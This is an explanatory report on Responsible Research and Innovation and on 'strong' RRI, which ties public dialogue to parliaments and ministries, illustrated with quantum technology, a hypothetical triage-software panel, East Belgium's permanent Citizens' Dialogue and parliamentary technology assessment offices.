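# Strong Responsible Research and Innovation and public participation in emerging technologies

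## What is Responsible Research and Innovation?

Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI) is an approach to science policy in which researchers, funders and governments try to anticipate the effects of new technologies, include the public in decisions about them, and adjust research in response. The European Commission took up the term around 2011, and research councils and universities in several countries have since adopted some form of it. They apply it mostly to emerging technologies, such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology or artificial intelligence, whose uses, effects and rules are still unsettled. Supporters of RRI share this broad outline but disagree about the rest, especially what should happen after the public has given its views. In 2017 the technology-assessment scholars Christopher Coenen and Armin Grunwald proposed a "strong" RRI, which ties dialogue and public engagement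 to parliaments or other core policy processes.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The problem behind RRI predates the term. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow", a line from the book that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

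Collingridge calls the later state entrenchment. Other technologies, firms and habits grow up around a technology, so that changing it means changing them too. The Dutch system of electronic patient records is a fair example. The government had spent 300 million euros on it over fifteen years when the senate voted it down in 2011 over unresolved privacy questions. According to *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* (von Schomberg, 2013), engineers drove the project at first, and nobody dealt with questions such as who owns the data or who answers for mistakes until the system was technically mature. The case illustrates the difficulty of changing a technology late better than the difficulty of foreseeing its problems early, because the developers could have found out in the 1990s, by asking, that patients would care who read their records.

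*Collingridge and Educational Technology* (Croy, 1996) restates Collingridge's passage as a formal argument in which a technology is either at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or at a late stage, when change is expensive and slow. This version makes it easier to see how the argument might fail. Early ignorance may be only partial, as in the Dutch case. There may be a usable middle stage, in which social scientists work beside engineers while the design can still change, and several RRI authors favour this "midstream" approach. Late change may also be less expensive than the argument assumes.

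Collingridge accepted that decision-makers will often be wrong about the future, and concluded that they should prefer technologies whose errors they can correct cheaply and should keep several options open. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". An electricity system with many small plants has a lower control cost than one with a few huge plants, because the owner of a bad small plant can close it. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Society gives up some economies of scale in return for this flexibility.

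Genus and Stirling argue that writers on RRI often cite Collingridge's dilemma but rarely his remedies. They also criticise Collingridge himself. He wanted the people affected by a technology to share in decisions about it, but he never explained how to identify them or how they could exert influence against stronger interests. Participation has to solve both problems, and Genus and Stirling think that RRI is still struggling to do so.

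*Introducing the dilemma of societal alignment for inclusive and responsible research* (Ribeiro, Bengtsson et al., 2018) describes, alongside Collingridge's problem, the difficulty of aligning science and technology with the values and needs of different publics. Better foresight would not remove this difficulty, because those publics want different things. Two groups could agree on what a genetically modified crop will do to farming and still disagree about whether to plant it.

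### From technology assessment to European policy

Technology assessment is the systematic study of a technology's likely effects in order to advise decision-makers. Its first formal institutions appeared in the 1970s, and at first experts did the work. From the 1980s, practitioners began to involve the groups a technology would affect, and Dutch researchers developed "constructive" technology assessment, which aims to change a design during development instead of reporting on it afterwards.

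A separate line of work began at the end of the 1980s with the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA. Alongside the laboratory work, ethicists, lawyers and social scientists studied the project's ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI, or ELSA in Europe, where "aspects" usually replaces "implications"). Critics commonly object that these studies assessed risks and ethical problems but left the direction of research to others.

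Genetically modified food made that criticism hard to ignore. When the first shipment of modified soya reached Rotterdam in 1996, Greenpeace and other environmental groups rejected it, and by 1998 Europe had a de facto moratorium. Von Schomberg blames the producer, Monsanto, for trying to present Europeans with a fait accompli, and a regulatory system that examined only safety when the objections concerned farming, the environment and society at large. Policymakers who were about to spend heavily on nanotechnology wanted to avoid a similar conflict.

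In May 2011 the European Commission's research directorate invited academics and officials to Brussels, where its director, Octavi Quintana, told them, "We need your help to define responsible research and innovation." *Responsible Research and Innovation* (Owen, Macnaghten and Stilgoe, 2012) describes a second meeting a week later at the French embassy in London. There Gilles Laroche, who headed the Commission's science-and-society programme, promised money for research on RRI, and René von Schomberg, a philosopher on the Commission's staff, circulated a working definition. The policy thus had a name and a promise of funding before anyone had settled its content. RRI later became a cross-cutting theme of Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020.

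### Three versions of RRI

Von Schomberg's definition of RRI is the one later writers quote most. He describes an open, two-way process in which innovators and other groups in society "become mutually responsive to each other" and consider whether an innovation, and the products that firms sell as a result, will be ethically acceptable, sustainable and desirable for society. In this process, companies have to look beyond the market and campaign groups beyond the risks, because both share responsibility for the outcome. Von Schomberg judges the results by the EU's own law. "Acceptable" means compatible with the Charter of Fundamental Rights and with EU safety levels, and "desirable" refers to the aims of the Treaty on European Union, which include quality of life and equality between women and men. He relies on the treaty because Europeans have democratically agreed on it, although they hold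 competing ideas of the good life.

The move is clever, but the treaty lists aims without ranking them. Owen and colleagues object that some of these aims directly conflict, and that choosing between, for instance, economic growth and environmental protection is a political act that no appeal to shared values can replace.

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten took another route in 2013. Their framework names no goals, only four qualities that research and its governance should have:

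- **Anticipation**: researchers explore what might happen, including what nobody intends, through "what if" questions and scenarios. They do not try to predict.
- **Reflexivity**: researchers, funders and regulators examine their own purposes and assumptions, and what they do not know. Genus and Stirling add that they should do this in public, since private soul-searching makes nobody accountable.
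- **Inclusion**: people from outside science and government bring in their own views of the research and its aims.
- **Responsiveness**: the project has the "capacity to change shape or direction" when values or circumstances call for it.

Owen and colleagues acknowledge that the first three were familiar from technology assessment and earlier public engagement. They see RRI's important contribution as linking these to decisions through institutions. Citizens' panels on science had multiplied for decades, they write, but policymakers too often failed to respond. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council commissioned a closely related framework, AREA (anticipate, reflect, engage, act), which a range of other funders and projects also use, according to ORBIT's *The Six Keys of RRI*.

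The third version of RRI is a list of themes. The European Commission's leaflet *Responsible Research and Innovation* (2012) opens with the broad aim that societal actors should work together throughout research to align it with society's values and needs. It then divides RRI into six "keys": engagement, gender equality, science education, open access to results, ethics, and governance, which covers the other five. The Commission later dropped governance as too hard to put into a work programme. The keys largely restated topics that its science-and-society programme already funded, which made them convenient but disappointed those who had hoped for something bolder. They do have the advantage that an official can count women on a research team or papers outside a paywall, whereas responsiveness is harder to measure.

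The example of a smart electricity meter shows how much the three versions differ in practice. Von Schomberg reports that the Dutch authorities dropped plans for compulsory meters once they realised that outsiders, including burglars, could tell from the readings whether anyone was at home. Suppose a publicly funded consortium now sets out to design a better meter.

Under von Schomberg's approach, the electricity company, consumer groups, privacy campaigners and engineers would write a joint plan for the meter before design begins. They would ask whether it respects the right to privacy, how much energy it saves and whether it improves anybody's life. The campaigners would need a position on energy saving as well as on the dangers. The result would probably be a meter designed to protect privacy, perhaps one that calculates the bill inside the home and transmits only the total.

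Under the four dimensions, the consortium would first ask who else might want these data in ten years, such as insurers, landlords or the police. It would also ask why the engineers assume that households waste electricity because they lack information. Tenants and people who struggle with their bills would join the discussion and could reject that assumption. The engineers would then have to be able to change the meter, and the funder to stop the project. The framework does not list values for choosing between these responses.

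Following the keys, the consortium would hold a consultation, recruit women as well as men, visit schools, publish its papers and data free of charge, and obtain ethical approval for trials in people's homes. These steps are worthwhile, but the consortium could complete them all without changing its engineers' original design for the meter. The keys can also conflict, since open data would mean publishing readings that residents want kept private, unless someone removes the identifying details.

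### Why involve the public?

Scholars of public engagement distinguish three reasons for it, which Owen and colleagues apply to RRI. The *normative* reason is that people in a democracy have a right to a say in technologies that change how they live and that their taxes often fund. Like the right to vote, this right does not depend on participants being wise or on their involvement improving the outcome.

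The *substantive* reason for public participation is that it improves decisions. Participants may know things that experts do not, or notice questions that experts have left out. Carrier and Irzik (2019), in *Responsible research and innovation*, mention the sociologist Brian Wynne's research on the local knowledge of people near a nuclear reprocessing plant, who had lived with low-level radioactive fallout for years. They also discuss psychiatric patients. The available evidence does not settle how much distress a diagnostic manual should still count as normal, and people with the symptoms can contribute evidence of their own.

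The third reason, the *instrumental* one, is that participation serves an end its sponsor already has, usually trust or acceptance. Carrier and Irzik use the example of modified crops. Early contact with the public could make people more welcoming towards an innovation, or it could warn researchers and their sponsors, before they spend the money, that the public will not support it. They expect trust in science to grow either way, but they report no measurements of trust before and after a dialogue. They also warn that responsible researchers must sometimes disappoint the public, because science that went along with wishful thinking would not deserve trust.

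In practice, the reasons for involving the public are mixed. Quintana gave the Brussels meeting an instrumental reason, that civil society should come in "very upstream to avoid misunderstanding and difficulties afterwards", while the Commission referred to shared responsibility in other statements of the time. Owen and colleagues insist that RRI must rest on the normative and substantive reasons, because otherwise it becomes a way to ease the introduction of policies that governments have already chosen.

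The distinction matters because each reason implies its own test of success. Suppose the households in the smart-meter project attend several meetings and end up content with an unaltered meter. A sponsor who wanted acceptance has succeeded. Someone who hoped for a better meter has gained nothing, unless the meetings confirmed that the original was sound. Whether the households exercised a right depends on whether the consortium would have changed the meter had they objected, and their contentment cannot show that.

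### Formats of participation

"Participation" covers events with little in common. *Public dialogue* loosely means organised discussions in which ordinary citizens learn about a subject and give considered views on it. A *mini-public* is a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot to mirror the population, who learn about an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. Citizens' juries and consensus conferences, which Danish organisers developed in the 1980s, are both mini-publics. The table gives the usual arrangements, but organisers vary them freely.

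| Format | Who takes part | How they come to be there | What they produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder dialogue | Delegates of firms, campaign groups, trade unions, scientific bodies, regulators | Organisers invite them for the interests they represent | A report, shared principles or a code of conduct; sometimes only a clearer view of the disagreement |
| Consensus conference | Some 10 to 25 citizens with no professional stake | Organisers pick a varied group, often from people who answered an advertisement or a letter | A joint report, which the panel writes itself after questioning experts in public |
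| Citizens' jury | Some 12 to 25 citizens | Organisers draw lots, with quotas for age, sex and so on | Recommendations or a verdict on a set question, after hearing witnesses |
| Open public debate | Anyone who attends or writes in | They select themselves | A record of arguments, with no common position |
| Survey | Usually a thousand people or more | Pollsters draw a sample of the population | Percentages |

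Stakeholders and citizens have different roles, and Carrier and Irzik regret that the RRI literature so often lumps them together. A stakeholder is a person or organisation that has an interest in a technology or is affected by it. The chemical company BASF, for example, ran a forum on nanotechnology in which its employees met environmental and consumer organisations, trade unions, scientific institutes and churches. Such delegates know the subject and can make commitments for their organisations, but they also come to defend a position. Members of a citizens' panel represent only themselves, but most have no position to defend, so organisers can more plausibly ask them what would be good for everyone.

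The two mini-publics in the table differ mainly in who sets the questions. A consensus conference panel usually chooses what to ask the experts and writes its own conclusions. A jury answers the question it receives. If that question is how to introduce smart meters, the jurors may never get to discuss whether to have them.

There is also a trade-off between size and depth. A panel of fifteen is too small to be statistically representative of a nation, however carefully the organisers choose it. A survey can be representative, but its respondents answer on the spot, without hearing evidence or one another. The EU's Eurobarometer poll of October 2010 found 61 per cent of Europeans uneasy about genetically modified food. This showed that governments had a problem, but not whether labelling, different crops or different owners would have eased it. A panel can work out that kind of question over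 a few days. Open debates reach more people than a panel, but they attract those who already feel strongly, and a well-organised campaign can fill the room with its supporters.

Participants do not normally make the decision in any of the five formats. They produce a text or a set of figures, and whoever commissioned it may or may not act on it. Von Schomberg therefore wanted continuous public platforms instead of one-off events, ideally linked to the policy process.

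## What makes an RRI approach strong or weak?

Christopher Coenen and Armin Grunwald defined "strong" RRI by its link between dialogue and policy. Both worked at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe, and Grunwald also directed TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office. Their 2017 paper, *Responsible research and innovation (RRI) in quantum technology*, examined a small set of European policy reports on quantum technologies, which were just beginning to attract large public budgets. These technologies use effects such as entanglement for computing, secure communication and very precise measurement. The paper outlined a strategy for bringing RRI into the field by linking "parliamentary or other core policy processes" to stakeholder dialogues, to public engagement that supports decisions, and to a wide variety of other communication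 with the public.

In a core policy process, people with public authority make a decision, such as when a committee amends a bill, a parliament votes on a research budget, or a ministry drafts a regulation. *Democratization of Quantum Technologies* (Seskir, Umbrello, Coenen and colleagues, 2022) uses the OECD's list of four policy stages: choosing priorities, drafting the policy, carrying it out, and monitoring its results. A dialogue could feed into any of them, but it could have the most influence in the first two. The idea that public participation belongs inside policy advice was already familiar at ITAS. Hennen (2012), in *Why do we still need participatory technology assessment?*, had called participation an indispensable element of technology assessment, which he understood as democratic advice to policymakers.

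Stakeholder dialogues would not be enough on their own for strong RRI, because they leave most people out. Seskir and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum report on governing quantum computing, which calls for governments, universities, companies and other stakeholders to deliberate but treats the public as people to educate.

The proposal's public engagement has to be "decision-supporting", so the citizens need a decision to advise on. An evening where people learn about quantum physics and share their impressions would not qualify.

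Such evenings would count as "other" communication, along with lectures, exhibitions and press coverage. Coenen and Grunwald want these activities linked to policy too, presumably because a panel has perhaps twenty members, and everyone else can follow or object to a decision only if they are told it is coming.

Strength in this sense does not depend on the number of participants. Fifteen citizens who report to a parliamentary committee before it votes may count as strong RRI, even though parliament does not have to accept their advice. A science festival with fifty thousand visitors does not count if no official has to do anything afterwards.

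### "Modest and focused"

Coenen and Grunwald draw on the earlier debate on nanotechnology to argue that a strong approach to quantum technology should also be "modest and focused" in its themes and in how much of society it tries to involve.

A dialogue with a narrow theme is easier to link to policy. A committee may well vote on whether public money for quantum sensors should favour medical or military uses, but none will vote on quantum technology and the future of humanity, so a dialogue on that broader subject has no decision to inform. Narrower themes also seem to suit participants. Seskir and colleagues cite a 2018 British public dialogue in which people were confused or bored by how gravity sensors work but responded more warmly when they heard that the sensors could help monitor the climate.

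People in the field have disagreed about the boundaries of the subject. Coenen and Grunwald mention a 2011 workshop in Austria that included Hannu Rajaniemi, who wrote the novel *The Quantum Thief*. Some participants thought quantum technology needed this wider cultural setting, while others feared that fiction would harm rational debate.

*Quantum Technologies and Society* (Coenen, Grinbaum et al., 2022), a later text that both men signed, gives a better idea of what they mean by modesty. It recommends a "lucid and modest approach" that pays as much attention to constraints as to opportunities, and warns that exaggerated promises may backfire on the scientists who make them. It favors discussion of specific applications, the people they affect and the legal questions they raise over stock stories about revolutions and arms races. It also calls for a technology assessment of the field, and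 the German research ministry later funded one led by Coenen, ITAS's *Study on technology assessment for quantum technologies*.

Limiting the social scope of participation is easier to justify on practical grounds than on grounds of fairness. Mobilising a whole population over devices that hardly anyone has encountered makes little sense, but a small group tends to consist of people who already know the subject, and it can leave out others with something at stake. Seskir and colleagues use a distinction from design research between *direct* stakeholders, who use a technology, and *indirect* stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. Patients, for example, are indirect stakeholders in an electronic records system used by doctors and insurers, so even a focused dialogue about medical records would need to include them.

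This condition is in some tension with another of Coenen and Grunwald's assumptions, that the earliest stage of debate matters most because it gives a new field its meaning. Grunwald (2017) explains the reasoning in *Assigning meaning to NEST by technology futures* ("NEST" stands for new and emerging science and technology). Laboratory results start public controversies only when somebody tells a story about how they will affect people's lives, and the first story influences what everyone afterwards regards as an opportunity or a risk. For instance, presenting human enhancement as a way to even out natural inequalities would lead to a very different debate from presenting it as a way to gain an advantage in the competition for good jobs. Grunwald concludes that those who tell such stories are responsible for them now, whatever the technology eventually does.

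The argument is plausible, but he supports it with examples rather than a count of how often first framings last, and he allows that later speakers may turn a framing into its opposite. It is also hard to put into practice, because in a technology's early years there is usually no product to regulate and no bill to amend. Most decisions at that stage are about money, such as which research a programme will fund and which applications it will favour. A strong approach that starts early would therefore have to be tied to research budgets first and to legislation later.

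### Is "strong" a reference to Benjamin Barber?

The word "strong" in strong RRI probably comes from *Strong Democracy* (1984) by the American political theorist Benjamin Barber, which Coenen and Grunwald cite. Two years after their article, Grunwald told Nierling and Torgersen (2019), in *Balancing engagement and neutrality in technology assessment*, that technology assessment is committed to a particular type of democracy, "namely the 'strong' democracy of Benjamin Barber", or the deliberative democracy of Jürgen Habermas and others. This evidence is indirect because he was speaking of technology assessment, not RRI.

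If this is an allusion to Barber, it is a loose one. He wanted all citizens to govern themselves directly in at least some matters for some of the time, and he dismissed representative democracy as "thin". Delvenne and Parotte, in *Technology assessment and democratic theories*, quote his complaint that representation "steals from individuals the ultimate responsibility for their values, beliefs, and actions". His remedies included neighbourhood assemblies, experiments with electronic voting and televised town meetings. Coenen and Grunwald propose to feed public discussion into parliaments, which Barber distrusted, but they share his view that political talk should lead to action.

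Grunwald held that technology assessors should defend democracy but not favour one technology over another, unless an inclusive assessment has itself reached a clear result. Pierre Delvenne, a political scientist who took part in the same interview, replied that assessors are never neutral about technologies either, because their choice of topics and their conclusions favour some futures over others. The two disagree about whether a fair procedure can separate a conclusion from the preferences of those who organised it. This problem is more serious when a dialogue has a route to parliament, because a slanted question that would do little harm at an isolated event can then bias the answer a committee receives.

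### Other uses of "strong" and "weak"

Griesdoorn, Kroesen and colleagues (2023) observe in *The presence of Responsible Research and Innovation* that RRI has no agreed definition, and "weak RRI" has none either. As a counterpart to Coenen and Grunwald's proposal, this report uses "weak RRI" for RRI whose dialogue, outreach or ethics work is not tied to any decision-maker's procedure. The label is not an insult, since an ethics seminar may persuade a laboratory to change an experiment without a minister's involvement. Weak RRI does have a typical failing, which Delvenne and Parotte describe when they note the criticism that participatory experiments have drifted away from real protests and controversies and become "lab participation", run by organisers under controlled conditions.

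In *It takes two to tango* (2023), the philosophers Lucien von Schomberg and Vincent Blok use "weak" and "strong" in a different sense. (Lucien is not René von Schomberg of the European Commission.) They call responsible innovation weak when it adds ethical requirements to an idea of innovation that still revolves around technology and markets. Strong responsible innovation starts from a political idea of innovation, which they develop from Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition*. Arendt distinguished labour, which keeps people alive, from work, which produces lasting objects, and from action, in which people speak and begin something new in public. A table is a product of work that can be used for private bookkeeping or for a parliamentary debate. Von Schomberg and Blok think innovation can also serve private or public purposes, and they want more of it to serve public ones. They argue that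 innovators should involve citizens directly, not only the delegates of interest groups, and should make things that encourage people to speak up and act.

An approach can be strong in one sense and weak in the other. Von Schomberg and Blok count Debian, a free operating system, as a step towards strong responsible innovation. Its developers and users run the project under their own constitution and social contract, and no parliament or ministry is involved. Now suppose a ministry consults manufacturers, consumer groups and a citizens' panel on a bill whose only purpose is to bring quantum products to market faster. That could satisfy Coenen and Grunwald, but von Schomberg and Blok would regard it as weak because its aim is commercial. Von Schomberg and Blok acknowledge that their account is mostly conceptual so far and would benefit from empirical work.

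Griesdoorn and colleagues use the terms more casually. They see a "strong RRI approach" in the documents of the Dutch quantum programme, which drew partly on European funds that come with RRI objectives. They then grouped officials who work on quantum policy by how they ranked a set of statements, and found four shared outlooks on innovation. Some RRI principles were weak or missing in each outlook, so a programme can be strong in its documents even if the officials who work on it only partly share its principles.

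### Access and influence

Companies that build quantum computers often speak of "democratising" them. IBM put one online in May 2016 for anyone to use, and by 2022 it reported spending more than 100 million dollars on quantum education over five years and reaching three million people. Seskir and colleagues consider such efforts useful but distinguish democratising *access* to a technology from democratising the technology itself. A student who runs a program on IBM's machine has no say in what IBM builds next, who may buy it or which research the government funds.

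Seskir and colleagues describe three theories of democracy, which differ on how people might get a say. In representative democracy, voters elect others to represent their values, so a citizen might influence quantum technology by supporting politicians who favour a certain funding scheme. In participatory democracy, as many people as possible take part directly, and they select themselves. Deliberative democracy relies on mini-publics, whose members study a question until they can say what they "strongly agree on". Seskir and colleagues classify strong RRI as deliberative, but it looks more like a mixture, since elected representatives take the final decision and the wider communication reaches people who are not on any panel.

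Seskir and colleagues also distinguish between valuing democracy as a means and valuing it for itself, which resembles the distinction between instrumental and normative reasons for participation. A company or ministry may inform people to make them less hesitant about a product, or so that they can defend their own positions. Seskir and colleagues think strong RRI is beneficial under any of the three theories, provided that its organisers value democracy for itself.

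This proviso is hard to check, because outsiders cannot see motives, and it may not be needed. If a ministry only wants acceptance but must publish its reasons for rejecting any recommendation before parliament votes, participants still gain something from that duty. Without it, even a well-meaning ministry can forget participants once it gets busy.

Seskir and colleagues conclude that "access does not guarantee agency" and is necessary but not sufficient for a democratised field. They make a good case that it is not sufficient, but the claim that it is necessary fits less well with their own examples. They calculate that supplying every household in the EU with equipment for quantum key distribution, a way of exchanging encryption keys, would cost about 200 billion euros even if the equipment became a hundred times cheaper. Citizens without the equipment could still discuss how governments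 should use it. Participants in the British dialogue discussed quantum sensors without owning any, and voters can influence research budgets without visiting a laboratory.

People may even lose influence by waiting for access. Seskir and colleagues expect quantum firms to sell mainly to other businesses at first, so earlier choices may have fixed much of the design by the time ordinary consumers can buy anything, as in Collingridge's account of entrenchment.

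Seskir and colleagues warn that when participation has real influence over policy, a few well-placed groups may gain most of that influence, much as in lobbying. Who takes part therefore matters more in a strong process than in a weak one.

### Four questions

Coenen and Grunwald's definition yields a short test for any particular exercise:

1. **Which decision is it meant to inform?** A link to a policy process has to lead to a bill, a budget, a rule or some other identifiable choice. "Raising awareness" is not a decision.
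2. **Who must answer?** A named body with authority over that decision should have a duty to reply and give reasons. Without this duty the link is little more than a postal address.
3. **By when?** The reply has to come while the decision is still open, and early enough for others to dispute it.
4. **What could still change?** Engagement cannot support a decision that somebody has already taken. If only the wording of a leaflet remains open, the organisers should admit it at the start.

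Strength is a matter of degree because an exercise can do well on one question and badly on another. The test covers how organisers set up a dialogue, not what it achieves. For example, a ministry may answer promptly but reject everything, while a panel with no formal link may succeed because an official happens to read its report.

If a public hospital planned to use software for triage (sorting emergency patients by urgency), the nurses would be direct stakeholders because they would use it. Patients would be indirect stakeholders because the software would affect how long they wait, even though they would not use it.

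In the weak version, the hospital's communications office picks sixteen residents by lot. Over two weekends they question nurses, a software engineer and a patient whose symptoms staff once missed. They recommend that nurses be able to overrule the software, that the hospital publish the software's errors by age group, and that the software ignore patients' addresses, because using them might disadvantage poorer districts. The director thanks them and puts their report on the website. The residents have learned a good deal, and the hospital can tell journalists that it consulted the public.

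In the strong version, the same residents hear the same witnesses, but they do so because the health ministry is drafting rules on triage software and the parliament's health committee has to vote on them. The residents consider under what conditions, if any, hospitals should use the software. Nurses' unions, emergency doctors, patients' organisations and software firms hold a separate dialogue on what would be workable. Hospitals display the draft rules in their waiting rooms, with the date of the vote and an address for comments.

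| Question | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision? | None in particular; the theme is "the digital hospital" | The rules on triage software in public hospitals |
| Who must answer? | Nobody | The health ministry, in writing, on each recommendation |
| By when? | No date; the hospital signed its contract a month before the panel met | September, two months before the committee votes |
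| What could still change? | How the hospital explains the software to patients | Whether hospitals may use it, what data it takes in, and who can overrule it |

Suppose the ministry agrees that nurses may overrule the software and that errors will be published, but refuses to exclude addresses, arguing that they help detect local outbreaks of disease. Two of the residents tell the committee why they disagree, and the committee requires an independent body to check whether patients from poorer districts wait longer. The residents do not get everything they asked for, but they hear the ministry's reason and can contest it before anyone votes.

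Even this version would have been weaker if the ministry had removed the words "if any" from the question. The panel would still have had its deadline, written replies and hearing, but it could not have recommended that hospitals do without the software.

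## How can a public dialogue reach a parliament or a ministry?

To influence a vote in parliament, a citizens' panel like the one on triage software depends on a series of people who may never meet. Carelessness by any one of them can waste the work of all the others. Somebody commissions the dialogue and frames its question. Organisers recruit and brief the participants, who write a report. A public body then has to reply, and somebody has to check later whether it did what it promised.

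East Belgium (Ostbelgien) is the best place to observe the whole path from public dialogue to parliament. It is the German-speaking part of Belgium, with about 80,000 inhabitants and a parliament that makes laws on matters such as education and care. In February 2019 this parliament created a permanent Citizens' Dialogue by decree. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025), in *The Ostbelgien Model*, call it the first citizen deliberation with a permanent tie to an assembly that has lawmaking powers. They belong to a university team that has observed the Dialogue from the start and reported its failures as well as its successes. Its assemblies have mostly discussed care, schools and housing, so they are better evidence about procedure than about how a parliament would treat advice on a new technology, where firms and research ministries have more at stake.

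### The chain, step by step

A dialogue can fail because no public body asked for it. If a museum runs an excellent panel on gene editing that no ministry requested, no ministry has to read the report, and the organisers must find an interested official. In East Belgium, a dialogue does not depend on a politician wanting one, because a Citizens' Council of 24 former assembly participants convenes each new assembly. The permanent secretary, a parliamentary employee, organises it. A decree makes the assemblies compulsory, so Velghe and colleagues consider them safer from a change of government than similar schemes in Brussels and Wallonia.

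*Le Parlement de la Communauté germanophone comme laboratoire de participation citoyenne* (Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps, 2024) describes how the Council chose its first subjects. The public sent in 23 proposals. The Council discarded ten that lay outside the parliament's powers or concerned a single place or a personal experience, and invited signatures for the rest. Only two proposals reached the required 100 signatures. One was about care workers, and the other was about inclusive education, which teaches children with and without disabilities together. The Council then widened the first subject to include the people who receive care.

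The rules in Bürgerdialog in Ostbelgien's *Themenaufruf* call for a "problem" with several possible solutions and exclude yes-or-no questions. This suits an assembly meant to produce ideas, but it would be awkward for a new technology, because people often most want to discuss whether to have it at all. The worst question is one that somebody in authority has already decided, as when the imaginary hospital signed its software contract a month before its panel met.

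Each assembly has 25 to 50 members, according to the legal analysis *Der deutschsprachige Bürgerdialog aus rechtlicher Sicht* (2023). The organisers choose them by lot from citizens over sixteen who hold no public office, and nobody has to accept. The participants need to learn both the subject and what the parliament can do about it. The first assembly met four times in 2020 and heard from carers, nurses, managers and teachers, but the pandemic kept its members from visiting care homes. Nobody explained which policies already existed or where the parliament's legal powers ended, so the members asked for some things the parliament could not do and others it was already doing. The Council now hands out an information brochure at the start.

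The people who draft an assembly's report gain power over its recommendations. In the first assembly, a few members drafted the recommendations between the second and third meetings, and the full group changed little of substance afterwards. Members of the second assembly, by contrast, were reluctant to cut one another's ideas, so they submitted 31 recommendations, few of which the whole group had discussed.

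Stakeholders may not agree on a text. König, Baumann and Coenen (2021), in *Emerging Technologies and Innovation*, describe the dialogues of SYNENERGENE, an EU project on synthetic biology. Industry representatives expected engineered microbes to save land and carbon, while many campaign groups called this greenwashing and expected more plantations and poorer farmers. König and colleagues call the result "inclusive disunion". They recommend aiming for a meta-consensus, which roughly means that the parties agree on which values and options deserve consideration without agreeing on a choice.

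*Organising stakeholder workshops in research and innovation* (Nielsen, Bryndum and Bedsted, 2017) advises organisers to record disagreements as well as agreements, and to give outside readers a clear message. It is hard to do both. A minister who receives two opposed opinions can quote the one she prefers, but if the organisers hide the split, the losing side will tell the committee about it anyway. It probably helps to record who held which view and why, so that the minister at least has to choose openly.

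Most citizens' assemblies have no formal link to lawmakers, as Gebauer and colleagues note, so nobody has to respond to their recommendations. East Belgium's decree requires three public meetings. At the first, the citizens present their recommendations to the responsible committee and ministers. Four to six weeks later, the politicians give their opinion of each recommendation and say whether they could carry it out. A year after that, they report the outcome. If the parliament or the government rejects a recommendation, it must publicly justify the refusal.

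The Citizens' Council handles follow-up, questioning ministers and committees during that year. The original decree entitled it only to written updates, but Velghe and colleagues report that, in practice, Council members arrange informal meetings with ministers and sit in on committee sessions, where they can correct a misreading before it ends up in a law. A one-off panel cannot do this tedious work because it has already disbanded.

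### What became of 45 recommendations

Gebauer and colleagues traced all 45 recommendations of the first two assemblies to the parliament's final reports in 2022. Two people coded each response independently. The politicians backed 8 recommendations unchanged and 18 in altered form, pointed out that 9 were already in place, and refused 10.

In 11 of the 18 altered cases, the politicians changed the aim of the recommendation, not only the means. In one case, the citizens wanted several interchangeable forms of training for nurses and carers, because they thought the courses in neighbouring Germany were more attractive. The government replied that it could not act without Belgium's Flemish and French-speaking Communities and that quality might suffer. It offered instead to make entry easier for students who already had some vocational training in care. Other changes were milder. When the assembly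 asked that residents share in running their care homes, the politicians liked the idea but limited it to future homes.

The figures count statements of support, because the study was done too early to check which recommendations the politicians carried out. They also combine assemblies with different results. The politicians refused 1 of the 14 recommendations on care but 9 of the 31 on inclusive education. The pandemic had interrupted the inclusive education assembly's meetings and shrunk its working groups. The politicians considered some of the refused proposals, such as themed days on inclusion, purely symbolic.

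Gebauer and colleagues blame much of this on politicians joining too late, and suggest consulting them while the citizens are still defining the problem. Early consultation would prevent some futile proposals, but a minister who helps define a problem can also define it narrowly. The parliament has since moved in this direction. The regional broadcaster BRF reported that all the parliament's party groups approved an amendment allowing its presiding body to propose subjects, from which the Council chooses. Velghe and colleagues welcome the closer contact but want to monitor how much control the parliament takes over the agenda.

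### Technology assessment for parliaments

In parliamentary technology assessment, the process starts with politicians who want advice. The United States Congress set up the first office for this in 1972, and European countries followed. According to the *Organisational rules* of the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), some parliaments now have a permanent committee for this work, some have a unit in their own administration, and others give a mandate to an independent institute.

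The Karlsruhe institute now called ITAS has run TAB, the German parliament's technology assessment office, under contract since 1990. According to the Bundestag's *Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung*, keeping the office out of the parliamentary administration was meant to bring in existing expertise, allow flexibility and reduce the risk of party influence. TAB's *Wissenschaftliche Beratung für den Deutschen Bundestag* describes how committees and party groups request studies and a small group of members, the rapporteurs, selects among them by consensus. The research committee approves the selection and later accepts the finished reports, which become official Bundestag papers and so enter its debates.

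This route is in active use. In spring 2026 the committees and party groups submitted about fifty proposals, and on 24 June the research committee approved three full studies and nine shorter ones, to run until the end of 2027. TAB announced that the subjects include AI agents, AI in healthcare and microplastics. The activity report that TAB (2026) published in May lists an earlier request, for a study of the military uses of quantum technologies, among the new commissions.

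TAB thus has an addressee, which most public dialogues lack, but it guarantees citizens no part in the process. EPTA's members use citizen panels and stakeholder workshops in their projects, but this is a choice of method. If a TAB study included a panel, the committee would receive its views as one part of an expert report and would not have to respond to the panel. The committee's "acceptance" of a report also does not commit it to any option in the report. To become strong RRI in Coenen and Grunwald's sense, a TAB study would need an organised dialogue feeding into it.

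The Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands, which the Dutch government founded in 1986, has more freedom because it sets its own work programme and addresses the public as well as parliament. It can take up a subject before any politician has thought of it, but then nobody in parliament has asked for the result. At a conference in Berlin in 2011, its head of technology assessment, Frans Brom, said that the Dutch had relied on continuous public consultation to set the political agenda on nanotechnology, according to TAB. The institute is still the Dutch member of EPTA, whose list of new projects in November 2026 included two from the Netherlands, one on digital autonomy and one entitled "Does convenience serve people?"

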